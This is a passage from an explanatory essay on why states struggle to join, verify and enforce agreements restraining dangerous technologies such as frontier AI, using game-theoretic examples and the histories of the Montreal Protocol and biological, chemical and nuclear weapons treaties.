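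Even if Martin and Kelly are right about the payoffs, each government still has to believe that the other will hold back. Donald Trump has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI "wins", and his adviser David Sacks said in September 2026 that "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). Trump's claim is about the value of winning, but Sacks's objection would apply even in a stag hunt, where each side would prefer to hold back if the other did. At a risk of 15 per cent, a government with that preference should still race unless it is at least 83 per cent confident that its rival will hold back.

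## Why do states stay out of agreements that would benefit them?

Even if all governments could trust each other to keep their word, some would still refuse to sign a treaty that would leave them all better off. A state that expects others to restrain themselves can benefit from their restraint without signing, and it breaks no promise by staying out.

Economists separate participation (whether a state joins an agreement) from compliance (whether it does what it agreed to do). International law has a strong norm that states should keep the treaties they sign, but no norm obliges them to sign. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that treaties can achieve little when no third party can enforce them. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, put the problem in a linear form that needs only a little arithmetic.

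### Why a treaty among ten states stops at three

Suppose ten identical states can each contribute to a common effort, for example by giving up a dangerous line of research. A state that contributes loses 5 units of benefit, and every state, including the contributor, gains 2. A state that contributes alone has a net loss of 3, so without an agreement no state contributes and each gets 0. If all ten contribute, each gets (10 × 2) − 5, or 15.

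States that sign the treaty choose whatever is best for them as a group, and they always keep their promises. States outside it contribute nothing. If *k* members contribute, each member gets 2*k* − 5 and each outsider gets 2*k*.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (contributing would give −1) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
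| 7 | 9 | 14 | 12 |
| 10 | 15 | – | 18 |

In a treaty with four members, each gets 3. If one leaves, the other three carry on because they still gain 1 each by contributing, and the state that left gets 6. The fourth member therefore leaves.

With three members, each gets only 1, but none wants to leave. If one left, the other two would each lose 1 by contributing, so they would stop, the treaty would collapse, and everyone would get 0.

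The treaty therefore settles at three members, the first whole number above the cost divided by the benefit (5 ÷ 2 = 2.5). The seven outsiders get 6 each, and none wants to become the fourth member and get 3. The ten states gain 45 in total, out of a possible 150.

The members of a larger treaty could threaten to stop contributing if anyone left. In a treaty of ten, a member that believed the threat would stay, since it would get 0 by leaving. But if it left anyway, the other nine would each get 13 by continuing to contribute and 0 by stopping, so carrying out the threat would be against their interests.

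Repeating the game does not solve this problem. Suppose one of the ten cheats for a year, then offers to make amends by contributing while the others punish it by contributing nothing. The punishers would get 2 each that year, but they would get 15 each by forgiving the cheat at once. In a group of three, the two punishers would get 2 each by punishing and only 1 each by forgiving, so the threat to punish is credible. In a group of four, they would get more by forgiving, so the threat is no longer credible.

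Barrett infers that participation is the main obstacle, because the worst a signatory can do is behave as if it had left. A threat strong enough to stop states from leaving will therefore also stop them from cheating. Harstad (2024) points out in *On International Cooperation* that compliance can be harder to secure than participation, because a state can cheat at any time and the others will keep their promises until they notice. Harstad's point seems more important for a weapon that a state could develop in secret for years.

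### Treaties are easiest when they achieve least

Making contributions more expensive enlarges the treaty. In the next table each contribution still gives every state 2.

| Cost of contributing | Stable number of members | Total gain with that number | Total gain if all ten joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 45 | 150 |
| 15 | 8 | 40 | 50 |
| 19 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

When the cost is 19, all ten states join because the treaty would fail if even one left, but each gains only 1. Barrett concludes that a self-enforcing treaty can include almost every country only when the world has little to gain from full cooperation.

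Real treaties have more members than such models predict. A common version of the model for climate change also allows at most three members, yet Harstad reports in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* that international environmental agreements average 25 members and that more than three-quarters have over five.

One explanation is that many of these agreements require little. Only 37 countries committed to cutting emissions under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, and Canada later withdrew. Nearly every country has joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, which lets each government choose its own pledge. The major powers also agreed to ban blinding lasers, a weapon they hardly wanted.

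Harstad offers a more hopeful explanation. Countries that expect to renegotiate soon invest too little in clean technology, because once a country has invested, it can cut emissions cheaply and others will press it to cut more. A long agreement avoids this. If one country stays out, the members may sign only a short agreement while they wait for it to join, and their low investment in the meantime harms the absent country too. This makes staying out less attractive, so more than three countries can join. The mechanism works only if the members are willing to wait and the absent country expects them to.

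The ten-state model also assumes that the states' contributions add together. But when the fastest developer determines when a danger arrives, restraint is closer to a weakest-link good, whose level depends on the smallest contribution. A state that could be first cannot free-ride by refusing, because its refusal brings the danger forward for itself as well. It can, however, demand large concessions in return for agreeing.

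### Clauses and trade measures

Negotiators can write a minimum-participation clause, which keeps a treaty from taking effect until a given number of states have ratified it. If the ten states set the minimum at ten, each knows that refusing will leave it with 0 instead of 15, so all of them should join. But this threat again lacks credibility, because if one state refused, the other nine could drop the clause, sign a new treaty and get 13 each, while the one that refused would get 18. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more members than their minimum, which suggests that the clause mainly helps states to coordinate. That is still valuable in a stag hunt, where a state is willing to restrain itself but fears being the only one.

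Trade measures change the payoffs. Suppose that members restrict trade with outsiders, which lowers each outsider's payoff by 0.5 for every member, and ignore for now what the members lose. An outsider facing a three-member treaty gets 6 − 1.5, or 4.5, and would get 3 by joining, so it stays out. An outsider facing seven members gets 14 − 3.5, or 10.5, and would get 11 by joining, so once seven states have joined, the rest join too.

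A minimum of eight members would then work without a bluff, because each of the eight gets 11 and would get only 10.5 by leaving, even if the other seven carried on. Once everyone has joined, the trade measures cause no losses because there are no outsiders to punish.

Using trade restrictions to discourage states from staying out depends on members being willing to impose them. Members also lose sales and supplies when they restrict trade, and those that lose most will want exemptions. Restrictions are also weak against a state that can make what it needs at home or buy it from another state outside the agreement.

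### The price of a signature

Members can also pay an outsider to join. If nine states are in the treaty, the tenth gets 18 outside and 15 inside, so it will want a payment of at least 3. Its contribution is worth 2 to each of the nine, or 18 altogether. Any payment between 3 and 18 leaves everybody better off.

Now suppose the treaty will fail unless the tenth state signs. Signing would raise its own payoff from 0 to 15, so it should be willing to sign without compensation. But the other nine would gain 135 between them, so the tenth state can demand up to 135, compared with 18 when its signature was not pivotal.

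If the treaty needs all ten signatures, every state can make such a demand. Full cooperation produces 150 in total. If each state insists on at least 20, the demands add up to 200 and no treaty can meet them, although each state would have gained 15 by signing. Bostrom warned in 2002 that this kind of strategic bargaining could make it infeasible "to bribe all the irresponsible parties".

Paying governments to give up weapons programmes also gives others a reason to start one or exaggerate the one they have. A government that accepts payment can reopen the bargain later. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea two nuclear reactors and regular deliveries of fuel oil in return for a freeze on its plutonium programme. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

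Governments can offer concessions on other subjects instead of money. Suppose a restriction on some technology would benefit one state by 10 and harm another by 4, while a tariff cut would benefit the second state by 6 and harm the first by 3. Neither state would make its own concession alone, but making both leaves the first state 7 better off and the second 2 better off. However, each side has more opportunities to hold out when a negotiation covers more subjects.

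### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, combined most of these remedies and is probably the best evidence that they can work. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam because they were cheap, nonflammable and nontoxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978, without waiting for a treaty. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in the protocol to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They soon strengthened this to a full phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones.

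Substitutes for CFCs made the commitment affordable. The American company DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, cut back its search for alternatives in the early 1980s, then resumed it as regulation became more likely. In 1986 it publicly supported international limits. A worldwide rule would create a market for the substitutes and stop foreign competitors from undercutting DuPont with CFCs.

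Rich countries also had reason to act alone. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that halving CFC use, as the original treaty required, would cost $21 billion and bring the United States about $1.4 trillion in benefits, even if no other country did the same. Most of the benefit would come from preventing deaths from skin cancer. In the ten-state model, this is like a contribution that costs 5 and gives the contributor far more than 5 in return. Barrett argues that every industrial country would have wanted to ban CFCs even if no other did. Protecting the ozone layer was enormously valuable, but the extra gain from cooperating was comparatively small. The hard part was bringing in poorer countries and stopping production from moving to states outside the treaty.

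Trade restrictions dealt with the second problem. Members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also banned imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from non-members. A country that stayed out would therefore lose its main suppliers and its largest export markets. The trade bloc was large from the start because the treaty could take effect only after at least 11 states accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it.

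The Montreal Protocol, which limits ozone-depleting chemicals, drew in developing countries by offering them money and extra time. They got ten more years to comply, and in 1990 the members set up the Multilateral Fund to pay the additional cost of switching to other chemicals. China and India had refused to join without such help, and their growing demand for refrigerators could have undone everyone else's cuts. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, which the members agreed to raise to $240 million if both countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich countries have since contributed more than $4 billion. In 2009 the protocol and its parent convention became the first United Nations treaties that every member state had ratified.

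Universal membership did not guarantee compliance. In May 2018, scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that emissions of CFC-11, used to make foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11. In 2019, another team used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government raided factories and tightened controls, and by the end of 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their earlier level.

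China was a member of the treaty the whole time, so the trade measures against non-members did not help. But the damage was limited, because a few years of illegal production added little to the CFCs released over decades.

Security technologies lack several of the features that made the Montreal Protocol work. Other chemicals could cool a refrigerator just as well as CFCs, but a government that wants a military lead will not accept a substitute that doesn't provide one. The only state with a new weapon might also be able to coerce the others, whereas a country that kept using CFCs gained no power over those that had stopped. One illegal factory could not destroy the ozone layer, but a single violation involving a dangerous pathogen might be enough to cause a pandemic. Secret military research also usually leaves nothing as easy to measure as CFC-11 in the air.

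The trade measures are more transferable. They worked because members controlled goods and markets that outsiders needed, and the same is true of advanced chips and the machines that make them.

### Why new technologies are especially hard to regulate

The risks of CFCs were fairly well understood by 1987. In *A theory of international technology regulation*, Rabitz (2025) argues that for most new technologies, two obstacles prevent strong agreements early on, when agreements could do the most good.

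One reason is that states have unequal capacities. States that have a technology see mainly its benefits, while states that lack it see mainly the risks or want a share of the benefits. The more unequal their capacities, the further apart their positions are when negotiations begin. For example, countries with nuclear weapons tend to oppose disarmament initiatives, and those with strong cyber forces are less keen to limit cyberwarfare.

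States also stay out because they are uncertain about what the technology will do and what it will be worth. A government that cannot estimate what it would gain or lose from an agreement has trouble deciding what to ask for. Two governments with different information may also reach opposite conclusions. A reluctant state can use the uncertainty as an excuse to leave.

Both obstacles shrink as the technology spreads and people learn more about it. But by then, companies, laws and investments have grown up around the technology, and governments have less reason to change course. Rabitz calls this lock-in. Weak early rules contribute to lock-in because later negotiators tend to make them binding instead of writing better ones.

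Synthetic biology, the redesign of living things, illustrates the early stage. A few industrial countries and China do most of the research. Poorer states want access to the technology or protection from its risks, while the United States has resisted international rules that would burden its companies. The results so far are mostly guidelines and non-binding decisions. Nuclear power illustrates the later stage. Within a year of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted conventions on reporting accidents and helping victims, but these dealt with the aftermath. A 1994 convention made existing safety standards binding, but its provisions for review were weak.

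These two cases illustrate the theory more than they test it. Rabitz has to assume that governments would have agreed on stronger nuclear rules if there had been no lock-in, but they might have refused anyway to keep control of their own reactors.

Unequal capacity can also make cooperation easier, because if only two or three countries can build a dangerous technology, an agreement among them may be enough to delay it. In Barrett's model, two patient states that both gain from cooperating can always sustain cooperation, while even three may not be able to. Some proposals for AI rely on such differences in capacity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition and be the first members of its governing council. It keeps the number of parties small so that the agreement can adapt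 quickly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that China and the members of NATO sign, while some less capable states may remain outside.

The history of the atomic bomb suggests that restraint may be easiest early, when nobody knows who would win a race. Rabitz's theory suggests that early agreements will be weak. Both may be true. Uncertainty about who will win can make a state more willing to hold back, but it is hard to write down what everyone is giving up when nobody knows what the technology will do.

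### Should the United States threaten China's trade?

When only two parties are essential to an agreement, the difficulty shifts from preventing free riding to agreeing on terms. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models restraint between the United States and China and finds that it can make both better off, by lowering the risk of catastrophe and the cost of development, while preserving each country's share of strategic control. The leading country might think it fair to preserve those shares, but the other country might not.

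Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in an October 2026 piece that the United States should be prepared to threaten severe restrictions on China's trade if it refuses a mutual slowdown. The threat would make staying out more costly, as the trade measures in the Montreal Protocol did. The deal would also have to offer China something better than permanent second place.

In the two-state race from the previous section, pressure and better terms can substitute for each other. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if one state races, and mutual restraint is worth 8 to the leader and 4 to the laggard. The laggard would get 7 by racing alone, so a threatened trade penalty must reduce that payoff by more than 3 to change its decision. If the deal is instead worth 6 to each state, a penalty of just over 1 is enough. But the leader would also get 7 by racing alone, so the even deal would tempt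 it to cheat too, and the laggard would need a threat of its own.

China has leverage over the United States. It supplies most of the world's rare earths, which go into missiles and drones, and many of the components in American data centres, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, Chinese retaliation led Donald Trump to back down, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. This is a serious objection to throttling, because China may doubt that an American president would go through with it. But China could also use this leverage to punish the United States for breaking a deal, which may make a balanced deal easier to keep.

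A threat is useful only if the other side can avoid the punishment by agreeing. In November 2026 the United States restricted the overseas data centres through which Chinese companies rent American chips. Hong Kong's main index of technology shares fell 13 per cent in two weeks, according to Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution*, which suggests that the restrictions give the United States leverage. But if they stay in place whatever China does, they give China no reason to slow down and leave the United States with less to threaten. To use them as Salib proposes, the United States would have to offer to lift some of them in return for a deal, which would be unpopular with politicians who want them for their own sake.

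Critics also doubt how long the leverage will last. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling has undermined the controls and that progress in AI now depends less on hardware than the policy assumes. Chinese officials say publicly that the restrictions only speed up their country's drive for self-reliance, but Chinese analysts admit privately that their companies would suffer greatly without American chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics*. The private admission is more persuasive because a government facing such a threat has a strong reason to play it down. But the threat will lose much of its force if China catches up in chip production, so the United States may have less leverage later than it has now.

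It is also unclear what the United States would settle for. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough and getting no clear answer. If the implicit answer is always "larger", no amount of US pressure will produce a deal that both countries would accept.

Others question whether the United States needs China's signature. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and argues that it has room to slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds that Chinese companies learn a lot from American models, so they would probably slow down too. If that is right, the United States could slow down without China's signature, and China could not demand as much in return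 for signing.

Domestic politics can keep a state out of an agreement even when its leader wants to join. Jeremie Harris, who advises the American government on AI risk, tells Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that a treaty with China is "a non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. Ratification takes a two-thirds majority. Bill Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate. A president can instead make an agreement that needs no vote, but the next president can leave it just as easily. Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement this way in 2016, and Donald Trump has since taken the United States out of it twice.

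## Can states check and enforce an agreement?

No court or police force can make two great powers keep an agreement to hold back a dangerous technology. If one cheats, the other's main remedy is to abandon its own restraint, which it can't do until it notices. Whether the agreement holds depends on how likely each is to catch the other cheating and how much a cheater would lose if caught.

### How the threat of a future race can sustain restraint

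In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each state got 6 if both held back, 7 if it raced alone and 1.25 if both raced. Suppose they now play every year for those gains, with no known final year. Each holds back until it catches the other cheating, then races for ever, a strategy known as a grim trigger.

A state that cheats for a year gains 1, because it gets 7 instead of 6. If its rival finds out, it gets 1.25 instead of 6 in every later year, a loss of 4.75 a year. How much that matters depends on *b*, the weight the state gives to next year's gains compared with this year's. A loss of 1 in every later year is worth *b* + *b*² + *b*³ and so on, which adds up to *b*/(1 − *b*). If *d* is the chance that the rival detects cheating in any one year, cheating does not pay as long as

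*d* × 4.75 × *b*/(1 − *b*) ≥ 1

which simplifies to

*b*(1 + 4.75*d*) ≥ 1

The condition is the same for a state that plans to go on cheating until it is caught.

| Weight on next year (*b*) | Loss if caught | Yearly chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 42.75 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 4.75 | 21% |
| 0.3 | 2.04 | 49% |
| Below 0.17 | Less than 1 | No chance is enough |

Patient states can therefore keep an agreement even with quite poor monitoring, because a small chance of losing decades of cooperation outweighs the gain from one year of cheating. But *b* also falls if the contest may end soon, since a state that has already won has less to fear from retaliation. Even a perfectly patient state should set *b* at 0.5 if it sees an even chance each year that the race will end before any punishment begins. If both states know which year will be the last, neither will hold back in any year.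 Nobody can punish cheating in the final year, so both race then. They then have no future cooperation to lose by racing the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

The example makes enforcement look easier than it is. It assumes that a state gains only 1 from a year of cheating, but secret research may give it a lasting lead. If the gain were 10, the probability of detection needed to deter cheating at *b* = 0.9 would rise from 2 to 23 per cent, and at *b* = 0.5 even certain detection would not be enough. The example also uses yearly payoffs, which assumes that both states survive a catastrophe and continue the game.

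False alarms are another problem. If monitors wrongly report cheating once in twenty years on average, a grim trigger will end the agreement after about twenty years even if no one cheats. An agreement with a milder punishment would survive the mistake but deter cheating less. Permanent racing also hurts the state that imposes it, so that state may be tempted to forgive, as the members of Barrett's larger treaties were.

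Repetition makes restraint possible but not certain. If each state expects the other to race every year, racing is still the best reply. In Root's model of the AI race, repeated play makes competition worse.

Patience can also delay the agreement itself. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that states must choose among many possible deals before they can enforce one, and that the longer they expect a deal to last, the more they gain by holding out for better terms. Suppose one deal gives a state 5 a year and another gives it 7, and both sides race while they argue. A state that holds out for a year loses 3.75, the difference between the 5 it would get from the first deal and the 1.25 it gets from racing. At *b* = 0.9 the better deal is worth an extra 18 over the later years, so holding out is worthwhile if the rival has more than about a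 21 per cent chance of giving in. At *b* = 0.5 the better deal is worth only 2 more, so the state should settle at once. Fearon thinks this helps explain the arms competition of the early Cold War, when both sides had reason to care about the distant future and still did not agree.

### Why verification weakens near the finish

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) applies the grim trigger to the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with general human-level abilities. In each round of the model, two countries each choose between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. Both gain from ordinary progress in AI, and one may also reach AGI, which ends the game.

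If AGI is unlikely in any given round, the countries expect to keep collecting those ordinary returns for a long time. Restraint can then last, provided the returns are higher when both hold back than when both accelerate. If AGI is likely to arrive soon, the advantage of getting there first matters more. The model keeps the chance of AGI constant from round to round, though Abraham and colleagues accept that it may rise as knowledge accumulates. They also stress that punishment works only if countries can detect cheating.

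RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, examines detection by modeling two states that cannot directly observe each other's compliance. Each government first decides how much more closely to oversee its own AI industry than it would for domestic reasons alone. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, each state can comply, race openly or cheat in secret.

Building oversight early matters because a government with no record of who owns large computing clusters cannot prove to a rival that nobody is using one to break the agreement. It may want restraint and still be unable to promise it credibly. It may also see little point in building oversight if it doubts that its rival will do the same, and that doubt can leave both unable to check compliance.

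Fear of catastrophe deters some cheating without inspection. In the two-state game, a government that put the risk of racing alone above about 13 per cent had no reason to cheat on a rival that was holding back. But RAND finds that this fear does not deter a state that cheats purely to reach AGI first. Only the prospect of detection deters such a state, and it deters less as AGI seems closer, because less time is left for punishment. In the yearly example, if a state thought the race had a 70 per cent chance of ending each year, only a detection chance of at least 49 per cent would deter it. If it put the yearly chance of the race ending above about 83 per cent, no inspection system would deter it.

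When AGI is close, only penalties that will still apply after it arrives can deter cheating. RAND recommends designing these early, while the threat of ordinary punishment can still back them up. One possibility is to promise each country a share of AGI's economic gains, which it would forfeit if caught cheating. But a country that cheated its way to AGI might be too powerful for anyone to penalise.

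The other recommendations are more practical. Governments should treat licences, audits, incident reports and registries of computing hardware as part of national security, because an agreement would depend on the evidence they provide. They should also invest in secure hardware and other ways of proving compliance without revealing secrets. In this model, oversight is close to a weakest-link good, in that the country with more to lose from openness determines whether restraint is feasible. A state may therefore even want to help its rival build oversight.

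*Agreements Have a Clock* calculates how much time a country would have to respond if another secretly broke an agreement. In its example, a leading country and a follower six months behind both pause their most advanced AI development. If the follower secretly resumed at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. Because both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, it would need only 8.6 months if it resumed after one year and 5.7 months if it resumed after two, even though the visible gap between the countries would be the same.

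Monitoring does not have to be very good at first. The pause is worth 2.5 to each country, compared with 3.2 for a successful secret advance and 1 for an open race. A 32 per cent chance of being caught in time lowers the expected value of cheating to 2.5, so the follower has no reason to cheat. As the time to react shrinks, monitors must find violations faster, which costs more. After about 19 months, the cost exceeds what either country gains from the pause. The pause could last nearly 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but neither country would agree to a pause if monitoring cost twice as much.

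Those dates come from illustrative payoffs and are not forecasts. The example also treats catching up with the paused leader as decisive, although in the same simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. With a 32 per cent chance of detection, a government that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three. A country that wanted to prevent cheating, and not just make it unprofitable, would need much better monitoring.

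### What makes a technology hard to inspect

Some technologies are much easier to monitor than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces the difference to two features, the first of which is how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship carries, but the nerve agent sarin and the industrial chemical ethylene glycol are both clear, odourless liquids. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are harder to tell apart.

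The other feature is how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy, which determines what else inspectors might learn. Inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about a country's other weapons, while those at a drone factory may discover trade secrets, weaknesses in drones that the treaty does not cover, or how many more drones the country could build in a war.

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies of the industrial era, dividing some into periods to give 29 cases.

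| Easy to tell military from civilian use? | Deeply embedded? | Cases | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 2, including long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements, with several ways to check them |
| Yes | Yes | 16, including warships and aircraft | Many agreements, checked by intelligence or restricted inspections |
| No | No | 6, including nuclear and chemical technology | Intrusive inspections or narrow bans in half the cases, no agreement in the rest |
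| No | Yes | 5, including cyber weapons and modern biotechnology | Almost no agreements |

Long-range missiles became easier to control when the two superpowers changed how they deployed them. In 1964 the Soviet Union was using the same rockets and launch sites for its space programme as for its missiles. The United States would not accept a missile freeze without inspecting both, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known open sites. American intelligence could tell them apart, so the United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limits.

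Satellites became harder to regulate by agreement over the same period. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also destroy it, and by the 1980s satellites served both ordinary military operations and commercial industries. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and American officials could not find a way to prove it was harmless without revealing too much.

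The missile case is encouraging for a strategy of delay because it suggests that governments can make a technology easier to check by keeping its military and civilian versions apart. This is much harder when military and civilian uses involve the same equipment and differ only in what people intend to do with it.

The dataset is better evidence of a pattern than of a cause, because relations between the superpowers also affected which talks succeeded, as Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge. Chemical technology and modern biotechnology get the same scores, since both are hard to distinguish from civilian work, have a narrow role as weapons, and are widespread in the economy. Yet chemical weapons have one of the most intrusive inspection systems in arms control, and biological weapons have none. The scores alone would not have predicted this difference, and explaining it requires a closer look at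 the negotiations.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be both hard to distinguish and deeply embedded. For technologies like this, they suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of possession. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 did this by banning the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their production. Use is easier to observe than possession, but others learn of a violation only after the attack. Such a rule also doesn't delay the technology, so it doesn't change *A*, the date of first access.

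### The treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, went further than the Geneva Protocol and banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Its negotiators deliberately left out verification. The Soviet Union would not have accepted inspectors on its territory, and inspectors would have needed access to a vast number of laboratories and companies. The United States had already decided to end its own programme because it saw little military value in the weapons, and it assumed the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat.

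That assumption was badly wrong. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes Biopreparat, a secret Soviet programme that ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people. It produced enormous quantities of anthrax, smallpox and other deadly pathogens, and prepared some of them for delivery by intercontinental missile. The same government had proposed eradicating smallpox. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after two of its scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik to Britain in 1989 and Ken Alibek to the United States in 1992.

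The convention's wording made the programme easier to hide. It allows states to keep pathogens for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" and sets no numerical limit on the amount. Researchers who develop an anthrax vaccine need anthrax to test it, and equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. Biopreparat was officially a civilian organisation that made medical products. An outsider who discovered one of its laboratories would have needed to know how much it was producing, and why, to tell whether the work was defensive.

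This exemption brings the two halves of DTD into conflict. A ban on all work with dangerous pathogens would be easier to check, but it would also stop research on vaccines and tests, which would push back *D*, the date when the defence is ready. Allowing protective research keeps the defence on schedule but lets a government disguise work on the dangerous technology as defence. Inspectors could help to tell the two apart, but they could also learn which diseases the country cannot yet stop, and a rival could use that information to choose a weapon.

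States later tried to repair the convention. Since 1987 they have been expected to report each year on their high-risk laboratories, defence programmes and unusual outbreaks, but nobody verifies the reports. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection protocol. Its ambassador argued that a cheating state could still hide important work at sites it did not have to declare. American officials also worried about commercial secrets, and biotechnology companies strongly opposed inspections because they had valuable discoveries to protect. Wasil and colleagues found that the convention's permanent support unit had three full-time staff.

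Inspections might still have been useful even though, as the ambassador said, inspectors would have missed things. If they had only a 5 per cent chance each year of uncovering a programme like Biopreparat, they would have had about a 60 per cent chance of doing so over 18 years. The more serious worry is that weak inspections would reassure governments too much. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that no treaty might have been better than one with such poor compliance. This seems too harsh, since the United States had decided to give up its weapons anyway. However, a government that trusted the convention might have spent less on defences against biological weapons.

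### Why chemical and nuclear inspectors get in

Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, faced a similar problem. A factory that makes pesticides or plastics may be able to make ingredients for nerve gas, and thousands of such factories exist. Western governments nevertheless insisted on inspections, and the Soviet Union accepted them in 1987.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has 193 member states, carries out routine inspections. Any member that suspects another can also request a challenge inspection, which can begin within 12 hours of notice. The accused country cannot refuse it, although a three-quarters vote of the organisation's executive council can stop it. Under an arrangement called managed access, the accused country may protect unrelated secrets by locking documents in a safe or covering sensitive equipment before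 the inspectors arrive.

Chemical companies accepted this partly because their industry was mature and had fewer secrets worth stealing. Many were also used to inspections by their own governments, since toxic chemicals endanger workers and neighbours. The companies helped negotiators write procedures that protected commercial information. International inspectors could build on existing national systems, which supports RAND's argument about domestic oversight. Biotechnology in the 1990s was newer, more secretive and much more worried about competitors.

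Nuclear technology is also hard to judge from outside. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 therefore lets countries without nuclear weapons produce enriched uranium if they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. But they also saw that inspections would show the Soviet Union that West Germany was not building a bomb, and so give the Soviets less reason to attack. Nuclear facilities are separate from most other industry, so inspections did little to weaken West Germany's security.

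Violations are sometimes exposed by people other than inspectors. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, much as the defectors Pasechnik and Alibek had revealed Biopreparat. The IAEA could then inspect the Iranian sites and find that Iran had broken its obligations, but under the Biological Weapons Convention no international body had the power to check the defectors' claims.

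### Who punishes a cheat?

Neither the IAEA nor the chemical weapons organisation can impose serious penalties itself. Both report violations to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. The other members suspended some of its rights in 2021, but Russia used its vetoes to block stronger penalties.

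In the yearly example, *d* is the chance that a state is both caught and punished. If inspectors find 80 per cent of violations but the other states respond to only one in four of those, *d* is 20 per cent, which is slightly too low to deter a state with *b* = 0.5. Two great powers with a treaty of their own would not need the Security Council to act, because each could respond to a violation by resuming its own programme. Smaller states without a programme to resume could not make this threat.

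Enforcement also requires that states that comply get what they were promised. The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, partly because the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its role in regional conflicts. IAEA reports showed that Iran kept to the limits at first, but the restored sanctions gave it little reason to go on complying, and it began to exceed the limits as the sanctions tightened.

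An unrelated dispute can end inspections too. The New START treaty let the United States and Russia inspect each other's nuclear forces, but Russia stopped the visits in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the warhead limits, but without inspections each had to rely much more on satellites and spies to check the other's compliance.

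## How much can one state or a coalition achieve without universal agreement?

A government can speed up a defence without having to trust other states. In the baseline example, bringing the defence forward by two years cut the window of vulnerability from four years to two, and the chance of catastrophe from about 19 per cent to about 10 per cent. One country could pay for that alone, without any other state signing an agreement or admitting inspectors. Giving up the dangerous technology instead would achieve nothing if a rival was also due to reach it in year 10.

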